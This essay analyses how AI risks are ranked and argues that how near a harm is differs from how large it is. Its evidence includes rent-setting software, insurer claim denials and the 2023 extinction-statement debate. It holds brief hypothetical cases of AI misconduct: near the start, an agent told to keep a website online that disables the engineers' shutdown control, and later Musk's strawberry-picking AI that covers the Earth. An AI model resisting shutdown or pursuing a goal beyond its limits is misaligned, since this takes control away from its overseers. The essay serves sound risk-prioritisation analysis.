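# Confusing how near an AI risk is with how large it is

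## What is compared when AI risks are ranked

The governments, companies, universities and charities that try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) cannot work on every risk at once. So they rank the risks, sometimes with explicit estimates but more often by a general sense of what matters. Some people put current harms first, and others put possible catastrophes first. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people confuse how near a risk is with how large it is, a mistake they make in both directions.

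Most of the troublesome comparisons are between two kinds of harm. Corporate-amplification harm occurs when AI makes a company better at pursuing incentives it already had. For example, a health insurer earns more when it refuses claims. A program that reviews a claim in seconds lets it refuse many more, and some patients go without treatment. Autonomous-agent risk is the risk that an AI system acting on its own to pursue a goal causes harm that nobody ordered. For example, if a firm tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) to keep a website online at all times, the agent might disable the control that engineers use to shut it down, because a shutdown would take the site offline.

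The two families differ in cause, but knowing a risk's cause does little to establish its size. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sort risks by what causes them and, separately, by how bad they can get. Their category of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended, covers autonomous-agent risk. Corporate-amplification harm spans several parts of their scheme. A company that deliberately hurts people with AI falls under misuse, and the combined effect of many companies on a society falls under systemic risk. A company that accepts a known danger because profits are at stake shows what they call indifference, one of several amplifiers that make the other risks more likely and more severe.

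Grey and Segerie divide harms by severity into local harms, catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential harms, from which humanity could never recover. Risks from either family can occur at any of these levels. Mass unemployment, which can happen without any AI disobeying its instructions, is one of their examples of a catastrophe. An agent that exploits loopholes in its instructions during a minor office task does local harm at most.

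### What "real" and "urgent" can mean

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes some of the angry replies. The law scholar Ryan Calo wanted attention on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these are "actually happening". Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues".

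"Actually happening" is a claim about time and also about proof, since anyone can look at a harm that has already begun. "Real" can mean either of those, or that the harm is serious, or that it deserves funding. A listener who agrees with one of these meanings easily comes to believe all of them, so it helps to have a separate word for each.

Nearness is how soon a harm will come, if it comes; harms already happening are the nearest. Strength of evidence is how well documented the harm is. Magnitude, or severity, is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Priority is how much expected harm an extra unit of money or effort would avert. Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes.

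Outside AI, people have little difficulty distinguishing how near a harm is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how large it is. If astronomers knew decades ahead that an asteroid would hit the Earth, the harm would be distant, well evidenced and perhaps enormous. Contaminated water rumoured to be in the next street is a near harm with little evidence behind it. A cold that half an office has caught is near, certain and small. A harm can also be near, proven and large but still a low priority if nobody knows how to reduce it.

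People writing about AI tend to put the same properties together. Sætra and Danaher themselves describe bias in public services as a short-term and certain risk, and "runaway AI" that destroys humanity as a long-term and improbable one. Both descriptions may be right, but each joins a claim about timing to a claim about probability, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The risk matrix they propose, a chart that risk managers use to set priorities, avoids this because it has axes for likelihood and impact but none for time. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination by data-based systems at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, but warn that a proper assessment could move either of them a long way.

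The nearness error is to infer that a harm is the most important because it is the soonest or best documented. The reverse error is to infer either that a harm is the most important because it is the largest imaginable, or that a harm must be minor because it is present and familiar, just as most drivers give little thought to road deaths.

Each of these is a faulty step of reasoning, but the conclusion may still be correct. Calo, for instance, had a better argument than that the harms are "actually happening". He said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, the loss of integrity in information and the exploitation of natural resources. This is a claim about which route to disaster is likely, and if it is true, it belongs in the ranking regardless of when the harms occur.

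### The priority formula

The Institute of Risk Management, a professional body whose definition Sætra and Danaher adopt, treats risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence. The checklist they reproduce for assessing a risk also asks how much scope remains for better control. Add a weight for time, and these ingredients give a formula for priority:

harm averted by extra effort = probability × severity × discount factor × fraction averted

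Probability is the chance that the harm occurs if nobody makes the extra effort. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, measured in any unit the comparison uses, most simply lives. If a risk has several possible outcomes or spreads over several years, analysts do the calculation for each outcome or year and add the results.

The discount factor is the number that multiplies a future harm to give its weight today. A factor of 1 means a death in ten years counts as much as a death now, and a factor of 0.5 means it counts half as much. Economists usually derive the factor from an annual discount rate.

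The fraction averted is the share of the harm that the extra money or effort removes, and it depends on two further properties. Tractability is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources solves. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on the problem. It matters because a million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has one million and barely changes the budget of a field that has a billion. (The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by these two properties together with scale.)

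In this formula, a harm's nearness affects the discount factor and the fraction averted. It does not affect severity, since ten million deaths are equally severe in any year. Nearness is only loosely related to probability. Near harms are often probable, because a harm that has already begun has a probability of 1, but a harm due next year can be very unlikely and one due in thirty years almost certain. A long wait gives other people time to prevent a harm, which lowers its probability, but it also gives the danger time to grow. The date alone does not show which effect is stronger, so that has to be argued for each case.

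Urgency matters because delay can reduce the fraction averted. Effort that comes after the damage averts nothing, so delay is harmful when the damage is already under way. It can be just as harmful for a distant risk if the remedy takes long to prepare. If a disaster is ten years off and the safeguard needs nine years of work, that work has to start within a year. Urgency in this sense depends on when action must begin, which can be long before the harm occurs.

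Strength of evidence affects how far anyone should trust the figures for the other terms, but it is not a term itself. Suppose the evidence about some disaster is so thin that a forecaster finds probabilities of 0.1% and 1.9% equally plausible. To calculate expected harm, the forecaster should use the average, 1%, just as if a large body of data had supported that number. But the thin evidence makes further research more valuable, since a good study could move the estimate by a factor of ten or so.

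Critics of the extinction statement would object that this gives speculation the same weight as knowledge, and that people who guess at the odds of a disaster guess too high. They may be right about the guessing, in which case the remedy is to lower the probability and rank the risks again. Sætra and Danaher cite a 1989 article on risk management that describes two traps in thinking about existential risks, failing to perceive real ones and imagining false ones. Both are mistakes about probability, and a person can make either without confusing how near a risk is with how large it is.

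### Two invented harms

In an invented example, harm A is certain to kill 10,000 people a year for ten years, starting now. Harm B has a 1% chance of happening, and if it happens, it kills 10 million people in year ten. Deaths from A appear in official records every year, while the case for taking B seriously rests on argument and indirect signs because there are no deaths to record.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
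|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Begins now, lasts ten years | Year ten |
| Evidence | Yearly death records | Argument and indirect signs |
| Probability | 100% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A and B are equal in expected harm but differ in how near they are and how much evidence there is for them. Ranking A first because its victims are dying this year, or because records prove the deaths, is the nearness error. The reverse error is ranking B first because 10 million is more than 100,000, or dismissing A because such things have always happened.

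Two risks with equal expected harm can differ in priority, because the same money may avert more of one than of the other. Suppose the discount factor is 1 and a certain sum of money would avert 1% of either harm. Spent on A, it would save 1,000 lives. Spent on B, it might lower the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.99%, which also saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so the two risks tie. If the money would instead avert 3% of B and still 1% of A, perhaps because hardly anyone works on B yet, B comes first because the money would save three times as many expected lives there, and A would come first if the percentages were swapped.

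Timing can also break the tie. Any discount factor that shrinks over time reduces B's total more than A's, because most of A's deaths come before year ten. Waiting also affects the two risks differently. After five years without action, 50,000 of A's victims can no longer be saved, whereas all of B still lies ahead, though with half the time left to prepare. These are sound reasons to act on A first, but only to the extent that the numbers support them.

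The formula treats a certain loss of 100,000 lives and a 1% chance of losing 10 million as equally bad, which not everyone accepts. Some people would take comfort in the 99% chance that B harms nobody, while others think a sudden loss of 10 million lives damages a society beyond the sum of the deaths. The second group can include that extra damage under severity. Severity also covers tail severity, which is how bad a risk's worst and least likely outcomes are. If B also had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people, its expected harm would double to 200,000 lives.

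Sætra and Danaher report that some critics reject the whole exercise, on the view that putting risks into numbers is itself a political act, because choosing which risks to count favours some people's concerns over others'. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who see talk of extinction as a distraction or worse, would ever agree on a risk matrix. They suggest separating the evaluation of a risk from the political consequences of debating it. That is easy for A and B, whose numbers are invented. It is harder when the 1% comes from a company with something to gain from the answer. It is then fair to ask about the source, but as a way of judging how good the estimate is, not as a reason to rank risks by date instead.

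### Evidence that people favour the near

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) bears on whether people are prone to the nearness error. It tested whether a short deadline alone can draw people towards a task that is worth less to them. In one of its experiments, described in the newspaper Press Herald, 124 people chose between two tasks over several laboratory sessions. Both involved writing product reviews, and they differed only in the reward, which was three Hershey's Kisses (small chocolates) for one and five for the other. Almost everyone chose the task with the larger reward.

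The researchers then told another group that they had 10 minutes to complete one task and 24 hours to complete the other. A computer program seemed to assign the rewards at random, but the researchers had made sure that the reward for the task with the short deadline was always three chocolates. In this group, 31% chose that task.

The marketing newsletter Why We Buy reports that 13.3% of people took the smaller reward without deadlines and 31.3% took it with deadlines. The newsletter is a weak source, though its second figure matches the newspaper's. If these figures are right, the deadline changed the choice of about 18 people in every 100, and more than two thirds still chose the better reward.

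It can make sense to do an urgent task first because it is easier, because its reward may come sooner or be more certain, or because a person plans to finish it and then turn to the important one. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, a Johns Hopkins University news release (Ercolano, 2018), reports that such reasons did not explain the results of the five experiments. The effect appeared even when the task took less time than the deadline allowed. It was stronger in people who think of themselves as busy, and weaker when the researchers reminded participants of the rewards at the moment of choice. The last result is mildly encouraging for anyone who ranks risks, since writing down the expected harms is a similar reminder.

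The effect does not appear everywhere. Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, used a game in which players ordered tasks that each had a deadline and a points value. Players who planned the order in advance came close to the best possible score. Those who did not plan scored worse because they gave too much weight to the points and too little to the deadlines. Players leaned further towards importance as the conflict between urgency and importance grew. The mistake made by those who did not plan resembles the reverse error more than the nearness error, so it would be wrong to say that people have a fixed bias towards whatever comes soonest.

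A second finding concerns evidence more than time. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall usually goes along with true frequency, but other things affect it too, so the shortcut produces systematic mistakes.

AI has already caused many harms that people can recall. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 real cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, from car crashes to biased hiring. Nobody can remember a human extinction, but films and novels have given many people a vivid picture of machines taking over, which also comes to mind easily. Availability could therefore inflate people's estimates of either kind of harm, depending on what they have read and watched.

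Neither finding shows that any particular ranking of AI risks is wrong. In the chocolate experiment, the researchers could identify the worse choice because they had fixed the rewards at three and five. With AI risks, the size of the rewards is in dispute. The harm a person notices first, because it was in this morning's news, may be the one where an extra dollar averts the most. Finding out whether it is requires estimates of the four terms.

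## Ted Chiang's argument that AI strengthens corporations

Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, has made one of the clearest cases for putting corporate-amplification harm first. In *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, an essay in The New Yorker of May 2023, he compared AI to McKinsey, the management consulting firm. Companies hire consultants to find ways of cutting costs, and managers who want to dismiss workers can then say that they followed expert advice. Chiang expects AI to provide both services. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, reprinted two paragraphs that carry much of the reasoning. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

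1. Companies buy AI, as they hire consultants, to increase shareholder value, and the measures that increase it often hurt workers, customers or the environment.
2. AI also helps managers to escape blame, because they can attribute an unpopular decision to the software.
3. Obedient AI does not solve the problem. A program that follows every instruction faithfully, and keeps checking that it has understood, could still do as much harm as McKinsey has.
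4. Well-meaning developers do not solve it either. If one of them sells an AI that recommends only socially beneficial measures, most companies will buy a competitor's AI that puts shareholders first.
5. So as AI becomes more capable, companies will do more harm unless something other than the market restrains them.
6. The doomsday to worry about is therefore one in which corporations with powerful AI wreck the environment and the livelihoods of workers, and not one in which an AI escapes human control.

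The point about obedience matters most when ranking risks. Much of the work on autonomous-agent risk tries to make AI do what its users intend. If Chiang is right, complete success in that work would not reduce corporate harm and might increase it, because companies would trust obedient software with more of their business. At least some of the work on each risk therefore has to be separate.

The point about competition is weaker because it holds only while companies are free to choose the more harmful product. A law that binds every company removes the advantage of doing so, just as a ban on dumping waste stops a careless factory from underselling a careful one. The same reasoning suggests that autonomous-agent risk is more probable. If companies buy whatever earns the most, they will run agents with little supervision whenever supervisors seem to cost more than they save.

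Chiang's conclusion compares two doomsdays, but all the steps before it are about corporations. The comparison also needs a premise about how probable or how severe the other doomsday is. Two of his other essays offer something like that premise.

### The 2017 essay

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to pick more, and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields, destroying civilisation as a side effect. Chiang thought that this AI behaved like a technology start-up, pursuing one goal whatever the consequences, destroying its competitors and accepting no outside control. The AI also lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. Corporations lack it too, he wrote, because markets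 do not reward the people in charge for using their own insight. He argued that technologists picture superintelligence as unchecked capitalism because that is the behaviour they know.

This may explain why some people fear AI, but it does not show that they are wrong. Chiang accepted that the fears were sincere. He considered the idea that technology companies spread them to distract the public, a charge others have made since, and rejected it.

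He also gave more direct reasons for doubt. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had just mastered the board game Go in days by playing against itself, but its techniques were useless for physical tasks, and a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs was a long way off. That was fair in 2017, but it has little bearing on the risk, since an agent with access to computer networks can do damage without doing physical tasks.

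Chiang also found it odd that an AI could solve problems no human can and never ask whether its plan was a good one. But in his own account of corporations, the people who run them can see the harm and carry on because the organisation rewards something else. An AI rewarded in training only for picking strawberries could be just as clever and just as indifferent.

*Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, another New Yorker essay by Chiang, questions whether programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Olsen summarises the essay for the University of Notre Dame in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang's argument is the right kind for ranking risks because, if it is sound, it lowers the probability of the worst agent scenarios, whatever their date and whatever corporations do in the meantime.

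### "Already here" and "larger"

One reading of Chiang's argument is that corporate harm matters more than the risk of an AI covering the planet in strawberries, because corporate harm is already happening through the algorithms that landlords and insurers use. This reading confuses how near a risk is with how large it is.

The other claim is that corporate harm is larger, likelier, or the root of the other risk. This is a much stronger claim, and it fits Chiang's essays better because his doomsday is a prediction, not a report of current events. Corporate harm needs no scientific breakthrough and no AI with aims of its own. Companies already have the incentive and act on it, and every improvement in AI gives them better means to do so. They also set most people's prices and wages, so small harms from each company add up, and rich companies can lobby against laws that would stop them. Some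 researchers think ordinary incentives could slowly lead to a catastrophe this way, without any AI rebelling.

The claim about the root of the risk may be the best part of Chiang's argument. If a dangerous agent gets loose, the most likely cause is that a company released it too early to beat a competitor. Grey and Segerie count this kind of indifference as an amplifier. Reducing the commercial pressure would then reduce both corporate harm and the risk of a rogue agent. Suppose the invented harms A and B, each with 100,000 expected deaths, are corporate harm and a rogue agent respectively. A reform that averts 1% of A and 0.5% of B saves 1,500 lives in expectation. A technical project at the same cost that averts 1.2% of B and none of A saves 1,200, so the reform takes priority even though A is no larger than B.

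The main reply is that the harm AI does today by strengthening corporations does not limit the harm it could do in other ways. Nobody can use a town's flood records to estimate how bad an earthquake there would be. Corporate harm has limits because a company needs customers who can pay, employees who will carry out its plans and courts that enforce its contracts, so a company that destroyed its society would ruin itself. An agent that could keep itself running without any of these would not have that reason to stop. Whether anyone could build such an agent is a question about technology, which evidence about rents or insurance cannot settle.

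This reply shows that an agent could do more harm than any company would, but it doesn't show that such harm is probable, so it establishes less than some people who use it want. Ranking the agent first only because such harm is possible would be the reverse error.

Whether corporations are the root of the problem depends on how much risk from autonomous agents would remain without a commercial race, and we cannot estimate that from a critique of corporations. If engineers do not know how to give an AI reliable goals, a government laboratory or a cautious company could also build a dangerous agent by mistake. Chiang's remedy would remove most of the risk if engineers do know how, but companies skip the work to save money.

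### What rent-setting software costs renters

Some of the harm AI does by strengthening corporations can be measured from court and government papers. The best-documented case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used it to recommend a price for each apartment. Built-in rules sometimes overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

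Landlords wanted high rents long before they had software. The chance that a tenant will find something cheaper nearby normally restrains them, but less so when nearby landlords take prices from the same system. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated that the resulting coordination cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. Renters whose landlords used the software paid an average of $70 a month extra, or 4% of the rent, and more than $100 a month extra in six large metropolitan areas. At $840 a year per home, the total implies about 4.5 million homes. By the council's count, landlords use the software for at least a tenth of all rental homes in the country and nearly a quarter of those in buildings with five or more homes.

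The council had to model what those landlords would have charged without the software, because nobody has observed it. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains that the economists estimated how readily renters go elsewhere when prices rise, calculated the rents landlords would set if they maximised their profits jointly, and subtracted the rents they would set if each acted alone. The $3.8 billion is therefore an estimate of only what coordination added to rents.

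The estimate depends on landlords having coordinated. Researchers at the Wharton School had found statistical support for this in detailed rent data, and the council built on their method. The council calls its total a likely lower bound, because other landlords can also raise rents when their competitors do. But the estimate could be too high if many landlords ignored the recommendations. It also leaves out any benefit from software that responds faster to the market.

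RealPage rejects the figure. Its spokeswoman called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions" in Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025), and its lawyer claimed in The Independent's *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over 'secret algorithm'* that the company's use of private data had lowered rents. In the renters' class action, the formula for dividing the settlement money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The council's 4% is towards the lower end of that range.

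It is harder to say how much of the overcharge comes from AI in particular. The overcharge depends on pooled data and a common pricing method, and a fairly simple formula using the same data might cause much of it. The council's total includes Lease Rent Options, a RealPage product that works from figures landlords type in themselves.

Most of the $3.8 billion moves from tenants to landlords, so society as a whole does not lose all of it. An economist who counted only total wealth would record a much smaller harm, but Chiang would not count that way. In a passage of his 2023 essay, quoted in the Pixel Envy blog post *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he asks what greater efficiency is for if the savings reach only shareholders.

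In its November 2025 federal settlement, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and to train its models on that kind of data only when it is at least a year old. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the court had approved the deal, but the headline called the approval final and the summary called it preliminary. In July, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) sought similar limits on Willow Bridge, a landlord with its own pricing software.

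Forty-one landlords and property managers have agreed to pay renters $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing. A federal court in Tennessee gave the settlement final approval on 15 October 2026, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The fund covers seven years of rent but is less than a tenth of the council's estimate for 2023 alone. The gap does not discredit the estimate, because a settlement reflects what each side expected to win or lose at trial, and RealPage has not yet paid anything.

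### What an algorithm added to an insurer's refusals

In health insurance, the harm can be much worse than a high rent, and the numbers are less clear. Older Americans can get their government-funded health benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans, and UnitedHealthcare is the largest seller. Its sister company naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital by comparing the patient with six million earlier ones.

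Two families sued in November 2023, and Medscape reports their allegations in *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after a few weeks, although a physical therapist still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He paid about $150,000 to stay in the nursing facility for another year, until he died. Dale Tetzloff, who had suffered a stroke, got 40 of the 100 days his doctor recommended and paid about $70,000. A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the company did not use the model to decide coverage.

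*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. With a target like that, the projection nearly determines the decision, whoever signs the denial letter. The target also illustrates Chiang's point about blame, since the company can say that a doctor decided and the doctor can point to the projection.

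The families' lawyers say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. This widely repeated figure is the share of refusals that the insurer reversed on appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot simply be applied to patients who did not.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, has better data. The review covered 19 insurers with 86% of all Medicare Advantage members in June 2024, according to *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), a summary by the medical association PALTmed. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals,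 and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed.

So the insurers refused 120 out of 1,000 requests. Patients appealed about 22 of these refusals and won 20 or 21 times, and nobody challenged the other 98. About 17% of refusals were wrong by the insurers' own later judgement if all the unchallenged ones were justified, and about 99% were wrong if none were. The data are not enough to narrow this range.

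The insurers' trade association, AHIP, complained in *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. This is a fair reason to doubt that every requested stay is necessary, but it does not explain why insurers so often reversed their denials on appeal.

How much AI added is even less certain. According to testimony before the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), a 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the company was automating its reviews in several ways at the time. If automation caused the whole increase, it accounted for 14 of the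 22.7 denials per hundred requests in 2022, or about three fifths.

It may have caused much less. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, recalls documents that showed insurers looking for ways to refuse more of this expensive care, and they could also have refused it by hand. The subcommittee's letter and the inspector general's figures concern permission to enter a facility, but nH Predict estimates when a stay should end, which was the issue for Lokken, so even good data on admissions would not measure the program's effect on patients already admitted.

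The lawsuit may eventually reveal more. A judge has let two of the families' claims go forward (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*), and in March 2026 a magistrate ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families can represent other members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth was still revising its formal reply in September (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

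Damages might not measure the injury either. In their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families' lawyers describe the loss as the amount members overpaid for insurance that was worth less than promised. That sum could be large, but it would not show how many people went without care they needed.

### From $70 a month to a doomsday

The harm from feeds that rank posts to hold people's attention is even harder to measure. Chiang wrote in 2017 that Facebook's goal was to show people advertisements rather than connect them with friends, which gives the company a reason to keep them looking. But the harm is to people's time, sleep and mood, so there are no overcharges or refusal letters to count. To find how much of it the ranking causes, researchers would have to compare people who see the ranked feed with similar people who see the same posts in chronological order.

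Rents and refused claims show that Chiang's mechanism exists, and the council's estimate suggests that it can be expensive, but they do not show that it leads to the doomsday he describes. For that, similar systems would have to spread through most of the economy, do more damage as AI improves, and outpace the governments that try to restrain them. This could happen, but nobody has documented it, so the case for Chiang's doomsday rests on argument and early signs, much like the case for a rogue agent. People who call corporate harm both "already here" and a threat to civilisation are treating the smaller harms that have already happened as if they were as severe as the doomsday that might follow.

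Dismissing the overcharge because landlords have always charged what they could would be just as wrong. The renters' lawyers received about $135 million in fees and expenses for several years of litigation. If the council's estimate is right, and an effort on that scale removed only a tenth of the overcharge, renters would save that much in about four months. A harm far smaller than a catastrophe can deserve money early when it is this cheap to reduce. But federal prosecutors, several states and a number of cities are already working on this one, so more money would probably achieve less.

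Evidence for the larger claim would have to show the harm growing faster than anyone could correct it. Attempts to correct it have had mixed results so far. Renters began suing in 2022, as Realtid recounts in *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, and three years later RealPage agreed to stop feeding competitors' confidential data into its recommendations. The families who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 are still waiting for a trial.

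## The Nature editorial of 2023 and the claim that distant risks distract

In late June 2023, Nature, one of the most influential scientific journals, published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Unlike Ted Chiang, who asked people to worry about a different doomsday, Nature's editors asked them to drop the subject. They were responding to the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety had published a month before.

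The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The one-sentence statement they signed gives no date or probability, and it compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war in size. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the drafters first mentioned "important and urgent risks from AI", then explained that people find it hard to voice concerns about "some of AI's most severe risks". They distinguished urgency from severity. The Center also called it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer.

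*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two complaints Nature's editors made about talk of doomsday. The editors argued that it encourages countries to race each other in developing AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks".

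The editorial makes two claims, that documented risks should come first and that attention to distant risks takes attention away from present ones. Either can be true without the other. If the chance of doomsday were one in a trillion, present harms would deserve to come first even if nobody had been distracted from them. If it were 20%, talk of doomsday might well draw officials' attention away from biased hiring software, and that shift would be justified. Shifting attention is a mistake only when the new subject deserves it less, so the second claim doesn't prove the first.

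Some critics of the statement defended the ranking claim by appealing to urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once.

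This leaves out the possibility that the danger is some way off but preparing for it will take a long time. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to draft the statement as volunteers, took that view in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that even if AI smarter than humans is a couple of decades away, that is little time to build the international institutions needed to govern it. Someone who believes this can consistently call the risk urgent and still leave today's data centres running.

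### Price's reply to the ranking claim

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered Nature's editors with the risk-management rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks well-qualified people forget this rule because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

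The rule follows from setting any fixed limit on expected harm below which a risk can be ignored. Suppose a safety office ignores every risk with less than one expected death. It can ignore a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 500 people, but it can ignore an accident that would kill five million only if the chance is below one in five million.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a cold night made the seals in its booster rockets fail. All seven crew members died. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol recommended a delay, NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said afterwards that it aimed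 for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about one in 100.

Everyone involved knew that a failure would kill the crew, so the argument was about how likely one was. The example supports Price's advice to listen to experts better than his rule about severity. He admits that the expertise was clearer in that case, because the engineers had designed the part that worried them, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about extinction.

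Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. This is hard to apply because AI development has no clear equivalent of a flight. One chance in ten million for each new system is a different standard from one in ten million for the whole century. The limit is also looser than it sounds, since one chance in ten million of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. Matching the expected loss of life that NASA's managers said they aimed for in a launch would require a chance of extinction below one in a hundred trillion, which no one could ever demonstrate.

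Price's second point, which he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that the two ways of being wrong do unequal harm. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain, because a needless test does little harm and a missed heart attack can kill. A criminal court does the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If a needless precaution does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a warning that proves true does 1,000, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 1,000. Price concludes that people who want to set the risk of extinction aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to keep discussing it.

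This argument is strong for research, audits and emergency plans, which take little effort compared with the loss of everyone alive. It is weaker for a long halt to AI development, which could itself lead to deaths by delaying medical treatments. The distraction claim also affects the argument, because if every hour spent on extinction risk is taken from work on present harms, false alarms do more damage than Price allows.

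The standard objection to rules like this is called Pascal's mugging, after an imagined stranger who asks for a wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. If tiny probabilities count, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could forbid almost anything. Price finds the objection reasonable in general and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. But he thinks the objection does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

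The published figures support him on that. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Experts questioned for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, though a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction. If the researchers who said 5% exaggerated a hundredfold, the chance that human-level AI kills everyone would be 0.05%, which is still four million expected deaths, even counting only people now alive.

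However, Nature's editors doubted these claimed probabilities. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed numbers drawn from experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good answer to someone who refuses to estimate the risk, but not to someone whose own estimate is much lower.

Even if Price is right on every point, he has shown only that extinction belongs on the list of risks to work on. The ranking of those risks also depends on how much of each harm the next million dollars would avert, which his rule does not address. He rebuts the advice to stop talking about doomsday, but he recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together, so a reader could accept his whole reply and still spend most of a budget on harms that are already happening.

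### How much missing evidence should count

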